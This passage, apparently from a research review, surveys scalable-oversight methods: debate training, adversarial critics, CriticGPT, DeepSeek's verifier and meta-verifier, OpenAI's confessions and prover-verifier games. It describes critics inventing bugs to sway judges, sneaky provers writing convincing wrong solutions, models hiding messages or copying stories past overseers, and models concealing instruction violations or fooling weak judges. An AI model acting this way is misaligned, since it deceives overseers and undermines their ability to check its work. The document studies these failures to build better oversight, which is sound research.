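| **Output limits** | 50 to 150 words per critique, with private reasoning unrestricted | 768 tokens (word fragments) per output, including private reasoning |
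| **Measure of the judge** | MCC | Share of correct verdicts |
| **Judge during training** | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Increasingly rejected right solutions |
| **Solver's accuracy** | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose |

The solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because the solver's incentive depends on how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one. Suppose the solver has influenced a judge to accept 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.10 more on average. If a harsh critic instead makes the judge accept only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a right answer earns 0.25 more. When three in four answers are right, the first judge gives the correct verdict 75% of the time and the second only 46%, but the solver has more to gain from being right under the second.

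The choice of measure therefore explains part of the contrast. A judge that becomes too strict loses accuracy quickly when most answers are right, even if its verdicts still help the solver learn. In this example, the overly strict judge has the higher MCC, at 0.25 against 0.16.

Critique length is the most likely cause of the critic's success. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as Bob, and Bob overwhelmed the judge in a similar way before the team limited him. Speaking last probably helped, but it can't fully explain the critic's success, because Bob also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment.

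The ease of the problems also matters because, when most solutions are correct from the start, a critic has few real errors to find and many chances to gain from invented ones. Kenton and colleagues think the Qwen model already knew so much of the material that the researchers had to hold it back by restricting its reasoning. The Qwen baseline's accuracy was also still rising when training ended, so there was no collapse for debate to prevent. Because the two experiments differed in all these ways at once, and each version of the Qwen experiment was run only once, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

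Looking back on these experiments in October 2026, Carro and colleagues called debate a promising training method but said judge exploitation was an open challenge.

### What debate training costs

Debate needs more training steps than the baseline, partly because its learning rate is lower and partly because only half of each batch improves Alice's solutions. The other half trains Bob, whose work the developer later throws away. Sharing one model between the two roles halves the memory needed, but learning one role may interfere with the other. Debate also requires more complicated software, and developers have to find limits that keep the players balanced.

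The Qwen experiment was cheap, at about $250 for a run of 100 steps with 512 debates per step. Comparing four versions of the game, with three runs of each, would cost about $3,000, and using a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

Small models may be unable to play the more elaborate games. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in prover-estimator debate. In this game, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator estimates how likely each one is to be true. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Neither player learned reliably, and the prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim.

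Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through gradient-based training, but their results are weak evidence for this. The smallest prover, which they examined most closely, barely changed during training, so the experiment hardly tested what the incentives would lead to. They also rewarded the estimator for matching a stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the published game its payoff is the opposite of the prover's.

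### Mathematics with known answers

The Gemini and Qwen experiments both used mathematics problems with known answers. This made it possible to detect hacking, but it also made the judge's task easier than it would be in most cases where people want scalable oversight. A judge can check a sum by redoing it, but it has no similar way to check whether a research plan is sensible. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to resist on questions like the latter.

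In one respect, their game was harder than the one in the theory. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a faulty step doesn't settle that, since bad reasoning can still reach the right answer. Even if Bob exposed a real error, the judge might still have to solve the whole problem. In theory, debate spares the judge this work by narrowing the dispute to a single step.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to move to tasks without automatic checks. They suggest training a smaller model with a smaller judge, then using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, to evaluate it in place of known answers. That would reveal tricks that fool only the smaller judge, but a trick that fooled both would look like an improvement.

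## What became of the adversarial critic?

In Google DeepMind's debate training, the critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since built critics for practical use that are rewarded when their criticisms match an expert's verdict or when a rater finds them accurate and useful. This removes most of the incentive to make misleading criticisms, but it also means the critic is no longer trained as an opponent.

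### Flaws that only the system knows about

Critics might solve a problem that Christiano named "informed oversight", in which an overseer may fail to recognise a flaw that the system could have pointed out. Jessica Taylor of MIRI explained the problem in a 2016 talk with the example of a system that writes stories. The system could copy a story from an obscure book, and the overseer might have to search every book it could have copied from to catch it. The system could also hide a secret message in the text, which might take exponentially longer to detect than to insert.

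The system can do this without being cleverer than its overseer, as long as it knows something about its own work that the overseer doesn't. Taylor asked whether a system could learn to write a report with each story to help the overseer judge the story. The research agenda by Taylor and colleagues (2016) lists informed oversight as one of eight topics.

Showing the overseer the system's reasoning would help only if the overseer could understand how the system thinks, and the reference page *Informed oversight* asks for a solution that assumes less. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* suggests rewarding variety, because a system that can choose among many good-looking stories may settle on the bad ones. But the model that measures this variety can't detect that the system favours copies unless it can distinguish copied stories from original ones.

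William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed using a large penalty to deter a system from copying stories. If copying raises the reward by 0.1 and the overseer has a one in a thousand chance of noticing, any penalty above 100 makes the expected reward lower with copying than without it. He assumed that the system would take the penalty into account correctly, but a program that learns by trial and error might copy hundreds of stories before it first received the penalty.

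Christiano also considered making the system's reward the sum of the overseer's evaluation of the story and a measure of how informative the system's explanation was. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders saw a problem when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. Suppose the overseer gives a copied story 0.9 if unaware that it was copied and 0.1 after learning its source, and a full explanation adds 0.5. The system would then receive 0.9 for concealing the copying but only 0.6 for disclosing it.

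None of these schemes includes an opponent. OpenAI's post introducing debate added one by having the AI, or a separate AI, point out flaws in a proposed action and making the two sides compete. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that this competition is critical and that reward changes that look helpful could break debate.

### What a model can detect and what it can explain

OpenAI trained its first critics without an opponent. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate people who pointed out flaws in short summaries. Each model also learned to write summaries, so it should have been able to use whatever it knew as a writer when criticising them.

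The researchers then asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Labellers who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, although most of the extra ones were minor. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had hidden on purpose. Labellers found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The summary's author considered 71% of criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the help didn't noticeably lower the labellers' standards. But people could do this task in about ten minutes, which makes it an easy case for scalable oversight.

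Saunders and colleagues also measured something close to the informed oversight problem, which is whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't explain. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways:

- **By detection:** keep the summary that the model thinks is less likely to contain a flaw.
- **By critique:** have the model criticise both, ask a person how serious each criticism is, and keep the summary with the milder one.

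Detection picked better summaries, and its advantage was about as large for the most capable models as for the weakest. Among the artificial tasks, detection also did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension, perhaps because a program with access to the right answers checked each critique.

The gap for summaries suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model detected specific flaws without reporting them. Saunders and colleagues mention that a detector might recognise a labeller's writing style and rate a summary as poor because that person's summaries tend to be. That rating could be correct even if the model had detected no specific flaw in the summary.

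They also simulated a two-step debate, in which a summary counts as bad if a critique of it succeeds. They replaced the judge with a model's prediction of whether a person would find the critique valid and helpful. The method got better at telling an honest summary from a misleading one as the model chose from more critiques, but it never did as well as asking the model directly whether each summary had a flaw. The predictions may have given too much weight to minor critiques. One critique said that a summary of a woman's family should have named her children, and it was rated with 95% confidence.

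### Bugs planted on purpose

To train a critic by reinforcement learning, raters have to know whether its criticism is right. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by planting the errors themselves. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's contractors produced most of its training data as follows:

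1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and describes it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it at least once in three attempts.
2. The contractor reads four critiques of the code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description.
3. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it reports the planted bug, misses another serious problem, or includes a trivial or invented one. A final rating compares its overall quality with that of the others.
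4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and the critic trains on those predictions.

When the team left out the planted bugs, raters agreed less often about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

The team compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's review more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't always know the software libraries involved. Better reviewers surely exist, but OpenAI relied on these contractors to train ChatGPT.

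CriticGPT still invented bugs much more often than people did. The more claims a critique makes, the likelier it is to include both the real bug and a false one. To control this, the team generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + *w* × number of comments.

If each comment adds *w* to a critique's score, a critique with two comments and a base score of 2.0 beats one with five comments and a base score of 1.4 when *w* is 0.1 (2.2 to 1.9), but loses when *w* is 0.3 (2.6 to 2.9). OpenAI could therefore change how much the number of comments counted without retraining the critic, but the team didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer invented ones.

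The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic clearly found some real errors, but the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading a critique can itself lead a rater to give a lower score.

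The team directly tested whether critiques helped people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code, and critiques gave them no significant help. The researchers suspected that the test was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but had given the critic only one attempt at each. Reinforcement learning could create the same imbalance, because it also searches through many answers for ones that look right.

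McAleese and colleagues revisited the gap between detecting and explaining flaws, using models trained only to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A detector's verdict is therefore a poor measure of all the information a model has, and the gap found in 2022 may reflect the detector as much as the critic.

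The team never trained a new code-writing model with CriticGPT's help, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but acknowledged that a critic might add consistent errors of its own to people's ratings.

### Two ways to reward a critic

Suppose a critic reviews a correct program. A zero-sum critic earns 1 minus the probability that the judge accepts the program, while an assisting critic, like CriticGPT, earns a rating from 1 to 7 for the quality of its review. These numbers are invented.

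| Review of a correct program | Judge accepts it | Zero-sum reward | Assisting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports no bug** | 95% | 0.05 | 6 |
| **Makes a trivial complaint** | 85% | 0.15 | 4 |
| **Invents a serious bug** | 60% | 0.40 | 3.4 |

The last figure assumes that 40% of raters believe an invented bug and rate it 7, while the rest rate it 1. The zero-sum critic, like the one in DeepMind's training, does best by inventing a bug. The assisting critic does best by reporting that the program is fine, unless more than five in six raters would believe an invented bug.

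If the program has a bug that the judge can understand, both critics gain by reporting it. If the bug is hard to explain, the zero-sum critic may do better by raising a simpler, false objection. That objection misleads anyone who reads the review, but the faulty program still loses, so its author learns to avoid the fault. A person will act on an assisting critic's review, so it has to be true to be useful.

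Most of the code CriticGPT was trained on contained a planted bug, so it rarely encountered the situation in the table. That may be one reason it kept reporting bugs that didn't exist.

An assisting critic also depends heavily on the rater. When bugs are planted, the rater knows what to look for, but the critic learns to find the kinds of bugs that people think of planting. McAleese and colleagues saw this in CriticGPT, which tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs before they added the search for longer reviews. A zero-sum critic trains against an author who keeps changing, and its reward drops as soon as the author discovers a trick it can't expose. CriticGPT had no such opponent, although the contractors partly filled that role by looking for bugs that earlier critics missed.

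### A critic for the critic

Rewarding a critic for the right verdict doesn't ensure that its reasons are right. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) when they trained a verifier to mark mathematical proofs. Experts had given each proof a score, *s*, of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier listed the flaws it found and gave its own score, *s*′, earning a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. When a proof was faulty, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and making up the flaws.

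DeepSeek's solution was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws the verifier reports exist and justify its score. Training multiplies the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented flaw lowers the reward even when the score is right. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier was also used in training, the increase partly shows that the verifier learned to write reports the meta-verifier rates highly.

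The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also has to assess its own proof, and its reward is

0.76 × (score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment).

The self-assessment earns more when it is closer to the verifier's score and gives better reasons. If the proof is worthless, claiming it is perfect earns nothing, while accurately describing what is wrong with it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Admitting a flaw does not lower the model's reward, because the verifier marks the proof separately. By contrast, Saunders objected that under Christiano's scheme the explanation would lower the story's evaluation.

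Before this training, the proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. Afterwards, it usually identified the real problems in the proofs it couldn't complete. Human experts marked its best competition proofs and credited it with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their marks are better evidence than the 0.96 figure, since a model that had only learned to get proofs past its verifier wouldn't have earned them.

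By the last two rounds, DeepSeek no longer needed people to score new proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and a reported flaw counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed flaws received full marks. This works well if the verifier's mistakes are random, but a proof would also receive full marks if its only flaw was one the verifier always overlooks.

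DeepSeek's system isn't a debate, because its verifier isn't rewarded for rejecting proofs. But as the proof-writer improves, it still makes the verifier's work harder, because its newest proofs become the verifier's next training examples.

### Reviewing code at OpenAI

CriticGPT was not practical enough to release. Maja Trębacz, who had worked on it, later helped train a code reviewer for OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that programmers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They therefore want it to make only comments with a high value of

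*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a missed bug would take up 60 minutes of a programmer's time later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 20 minutes. A comment with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 34 minutes on average, and one with a 20% chance is worth −14. The reviewer should withhold any comment with less than a 37.5% chance of being right.

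The priorities are reversed during training, when automated checks on a model learning to write code should catch as many errors as possible. Trębacz and colleagues accept that these checks will be oversensitive. The checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code doesn't have. OpenAI therefore treats the reward model and the released reviewer as separate systems, and warns that using one system for both jobs could make it fail at both.

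The released reviewer can read a project's whole codebase and run programs, while most earlier reviewers saw only the proposed change. This helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that it also reviewed every change made inside the company.

| Measure | Result |
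|---|---|
| **Changes written entirely by Codex that received a comment** | 36% |
| **Comments on those changes that led the author to edit the code** | 46% |
| **Comments on human-written changes that led to an edit** | 53% |
| **Reactions to comments that were positive** | Over 80% |

These figures aren't error rates, because an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one, and figures of this kind exclude bugs the reviewer missed.

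That matters because the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks, and they take the similar results for Codex and human authors as evidence that it isn't. But if the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer makes no comment and the comparison can't detect the problem. In a separate test on known bugs, cutting the reviewer's thinking time hurt its performance more on model-written than on human-written code. The team suggests that model-written code may simply be harder to check.

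### Asking the author to confess

OpenAI has also tried asking the model that wrote an answer to report on it, as Taylor did in 2016. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output after its answer. This "confession" lists the instructions the answer should have followed and states whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI compares it to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards a model for reporting itself and lets it keep what it gained by cheating.

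In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it had broken its instructions 20% of the time, it would have failed to confess to about a fifth of its violations. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, for example about ambiguous instructions, rather than an attempt to mislead.

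In another experiment, a weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to fool this judge, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they included nearly every violation. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth with evidence is easier than making up a consistent story. This is plausible when a confession lists a specific violation, such as a faked word count, because the judge can look for it. A confession that reports no violations gives the judge nothing specific to look for, so checking it can be as hard as checking the answer.

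## Did prover-verifier games make model answers easier to check?

Prover-verifier games try to make an answer itself easier to check, whereas a critic helps an overseer by commenting on it. A stronger model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the main experiment, at OpenAI, people working under time pressure judged the prover's solutions about as accurately after this training as before it, while training only for correct answers made solutions harder to judge. But the prover's own accuracy improved only about half as much in the game as it did when trained only for correct answers.

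### Proof as a conversation

Prover-verifier games come from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that can do only limited computation that a claim is true. The exchange must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability.

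Suppose a man tells a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. She hides them behind her back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. He can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ even though she can't see it. More generally, a limited verifier that exchanges enough messages with a prover can check any claim in PSPACE, the same class that debate can check with perfect players.

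In that example, a person designed the test, but Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, used neural networks as both prover and verifier and relied on training to find a test. The verifier earns its reward by answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it one message and earns its reward when the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

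### Who commits first?

Whether this game leads to a reliable test depends on which player chooses a strategy first and whether the players have seen the particular question by then. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders.

| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| **The verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy** | It can choose to give that question's answer every time, without checking anything |
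| **The prover commits first, then the verifier, then the question appears** | The prover does best by revealing nothing |
| **Both commit at once, then the question appears** | A reliable test is an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the prover |
| **The verifier commits first, then the question appears** | Every equilibrium is a complete and sound test |

The prover shouldn't go first because of how it is penalized. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier assigns to yes. Suppose half of the right answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best estimate is always 50%, and the penalty is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier assign 90% to yes when the answer is yes and 10% when it is no, the average penalty rises to 1.20. A prover that commits first therefore minimizes its penalty by sending messages that carry no information.

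A verifier that commits first can use a strict test, because the prover will then adapt to pass it. The prover's best reply is to supply a valid proof whenever one exists. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best reply.

In one experiment, the networks looked at 10-by-10-pixel images, each containing a small red or blue plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour but could look only at the part of the image the prover chose. The prover learned to point to the plus when it had the colour the prover was arguing for, and otherwise to the patch that looked most like one. The verifier learned to accept the plus and reject the imitation.

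Anil and colleagues then stopped training the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected nearly all of them when a separate program searched directly for the most convincing message. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped accepted every false claim under the same attacks. This clearly demonstrates that competition can matter, but the researchers already knew what a good test for this task would look like.

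The theorem about the verifier going first also holds less generally than the table suggests. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that it depends on restricting the players' strategies, for example by forbidding the prover to choose at random. Allowing the prover only one message also limits the verifier to problems in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day let the two exchange several messages. In theory, combining this with training the verifier to do well on its worst cases restores the link between equilibria and valid proofs.

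Several such games used programs, half of which contained a planted bug, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The best versions improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with training it alone. A later change to the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate but had little effect on the games' average accuracy, so a poorly trained baseline may explain much of the earlier gain.

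### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the game to written solutions. They call solutions legible if people accept the correct ones and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover and verifier were both models from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

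OpenAI first trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging these solutions as in judging solutions from a less heavily trained prover.

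The game alternates between two kinds of training:

1. A new verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. The prover trains against this verifier. Its instructions tell it to be either helpful, and solve the problem correctly, or sneaky, and reach a wrong answer by a convincing route.

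Both models start afresh in each round, and only the verifier's examples carry over. The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average score for several attempts at the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets the difference between its score and the average if it is right or wrong as the prover's role requires, and the negative of that difference if it isn't.

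The table shows the calculations for one round with invented scores. It uses the same four solutions for both roles to keep the arithmetic short. Their average score is 0.75.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Distance from average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, right** | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| **B, right** | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| **C, wrong** | 1.5 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
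| **D, wrong** | −1.0 | −1.75 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write more solutions like A, and the sneaky prover more like C. The next verifier trains on solutions like C, marked as wrong. Suppose it lowers C's score to −1.0, which brings the average score down to 0.125. C now earns the sneaky prover a reward of −1, so that prover has to find a different mistake. Solution B, which is correct but had looked unconvincing next to C, now earns the helpful prover 0.375 instead of −1.

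Oddly, this rule at first gave the helpful prover a lower reward for B than for the wrong solution C. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule closer to their theory. It gave a solution its full score if the solution suited the prover's role and −2 otherwise, so a helpful prover always got a higher reward for a right answer than for a wrong one. But this rule worked worse. The two provers soon developed distinct styles, and a verifier could then do well by recognising which prover had written a solution, without checking the mathematics.

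### Did the verifier and the people get better?

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against them, using three reward rules. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. From the second round onwards, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps. Two of the attacks could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fifth round. Some other attack might still work against the later verifiers.

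The size gap between prover and verifier also affected training. When the verifier was another ten times smaller, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they hadn't tuned the settings for every size.

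The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over training. In an early round, it wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In a later round, it had to calculate how many gallons of paint would cover 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. It wrote that 1,150 / 400 is 3.25, which rounds up to 4 gallons. The correct quotient is 2.875, which rounds up to 3. The rest of the solution followed correctly from the mistake.

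In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They made almost 16,000 judgments. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds of training. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from the model before training, although the prover solved many more problems.

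The game therefore kept solutions easy to check as the model improved, but did not make them easier to check than they were at the start. The result is still surprising because nobody trained the prover on human judgments, yet the solutions a small model could check were roughly the ones a hurried person could check.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to check is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their accuracy as much as the solutions did.

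The method also needs known answers, both to train the verifier and to judge whether the prover has played its role, so it can't be used directly on the questions that motivate scalable oversight. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be clear on problems with known answers will stay clear on others, but they used only one kind of problem and didn't test this. The task they gave people was easy apart from its 45-second limit, while a proof that nobody could follow in a month may be hard for a different reason.

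### The legibility tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used "performance taxes" to mean the ability a model loses, compared with an unaligned baseline, when developers align it. Kirchner and colleagues call their version the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it must make its solutions easy to check. The prover trained only for correct answers solved about 80% of the problems, and the helpful prover solved about 60%.

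The legibility tax may arise because a model uses the same text to work out an answer and to explain it. Having to write for a weak reader may rule out ways of working that help the model find the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem without regard to legibility and training a second to rewrite the solution. This would also avoid pressure on the first model's reasoning, which they feared might teach it to hide its intentions.

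In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote each solution in one of two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. The sneaky translator saw the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. A smaller verifier learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, as in earlier prover-verifier games.

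Kim and Lee proved that when the verifier commits first, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every correct translation, and no text can make the verifier accept a wrong answer. The solver may still make mistakes at this equilibrium, but the verifier rejects them all.

The theorem assumes that the faithful translator gains by being convincing even when the solver is wrong. In the experiment, Kim and Lee reversed this, so that a convincing translation of a wrong answer lost points. The change seems sensible, since it stops the translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing, but it means they didn't train on quite the game they had analysed.

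One study ran two rounds with a solver and translator based on Llama 2 7B and a verifier based on Qwen2 1.5B, and tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | 9.6% |
| **Solver trained for correct answers** | 57.0% |
| **Solver plus translator** | 56.9% |
| **Ordinary prover-verifier game** | 22.3% |

The accuracy loss almost disappears, as expected when the translator copies the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check, but they report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round.

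The comparison with the ordinary game may also exaggerate the translator's benefit. The prover in that game lost far more accuracy than OpenAI's did. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be partly because it could not reason before writing its proof, and letting it reason first might reduce the loss without a translator.

### DeepSeek's proofs

The systems above check solutions against known final answers, but problems that ask for a proof often don't have one. DeepSeekMath-V2 instead relies on its trained verifier, and the meta-verifier checks the verifier's reports. This setup resembles a prover-verifier game on a much larger scale, but the training rewards its models much less for misleading one another.

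| Part | What it earns reward for | Does it gain from another part's mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof writer** | A high mark from the verifier and an accurate assessment of its own proof | Yes, if the verifier overlooks a flaw |
| **Verifier** | Giving the right mark for real flaws | Only if the meta-verifier believes in an invented flaw |
| **Meta-verifier** | Matching experts' ratings of the verifier's reports | No |

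The proof writer can raise its reward either by proving more or by finding errors that the verifier misses, even though no model is assigned to write false proofs. The reward for honest self-assessment weakens the incentive to exploit such errors but doesn't remove it, because the proof's score counts about three times as much.

Kirchner and colleagues had tested a similar setup, in which a single prover with no assigned role was rewarded only on the verifier's score. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training examples. Verifiers generally became harder to fool, but in the same flawed pilot study, people judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. DeepSeek also retrains its verifier on the writer's newest proofs, but Shao and colleagues report no such collapse in accuracy.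 Their verifier was much stronger and had to identify the flaws it found, and experts corrected its scores in the early rounds.

For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs to fix the flaws it had found, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds. If the verifier detects a flaw in only one check out of ten, and the checks are independent, the flaw will get past all 64 about 0.1% of the time.

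Experts gave the resulting proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. This is strong evidence that a trained verifier can guide a model towards correct proofs. But nobody measured whether the training made the proofs quicker or easier for people to check, so the score isn't evidence about legibility.

### Verifiers trained without an opponent

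Most of the verifier training published in 2026 has no sneaky prover. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets varied errors by drawing proofs from different models, problem sources and methods of writing. Several models grade each proof, and people audit the grades. The trained verifier judges proofs in different styles more accurately and helps to pick the best of several attempts.

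Relying on mistakes that models happen to make can also unbalance a verifier's training data. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that faulty proofs were overrepresented in its roughly 2,000 expert annotations because experts had concentrated on the risky ones. A verifier trained on these annotations may learn to reject too many proofs. The remedy was to have models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions and to add the repaired versions as correct examples. OpenAI's game avoids this imbalance by giving the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

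The labels can also come from software. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model writes each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. Lean checks the formal steps, and the verifier trains on the ordinary-language steps with Lean's results as labels. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs. A mistranslated step could get a false label, so the method is meant to separate syntax errors from mathematical ones.

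Training the two sides together can fail even when neither is rewarded for deceiving the other. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to write programs and to judge them, with a reward for each. If the model practises judging on pairs in which both programs are wrong, it can end up writing empty programs, because these are easy to judge correctly. The sneaky prover's reward discourages such answers, since an obviously wrong solution earns it nothing. With safeguards against this failure, joint training in *$V_1$* produced better programs than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

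### Complexity theory or alignment forums?

The basic design comes from complexity theory. Anil and colleagues take the two players and the requirements of completeness and soundness from interactive proofs, and compare their one-message game to the definition of NP. Kirchner and colleagues do the same. But the theory doesn't fully transfer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which a neural network can't be guaranteed to do. It describes work on "self-proving models" that keeps a fixed, human-written verifier and requires soundness against every possible prover.

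Much of the motivation for this work came from alignment research. Anil and colleagues cite the 2018 debate paper by Irving and colleagues and the LessWrong post in which Barnes and Christiano described their physics debates. Irving and colleagues had relied on an opponent to keep a debater honest. Anil and colleagues say they wanted instead to discover which forms of proof lead reliably to the truth, an aim they thought closer to the spirit of the physics debates. Kirchner and colleagues worked on OpenAI's Superalignment Games team and presented their method as a candidate for scalable oversight. For future work, they propose a game in which a prover argues for each answer in turn, which they compare to Hubinger's market making. Hammond and Adam-Day had grants from OpenAI and from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds.

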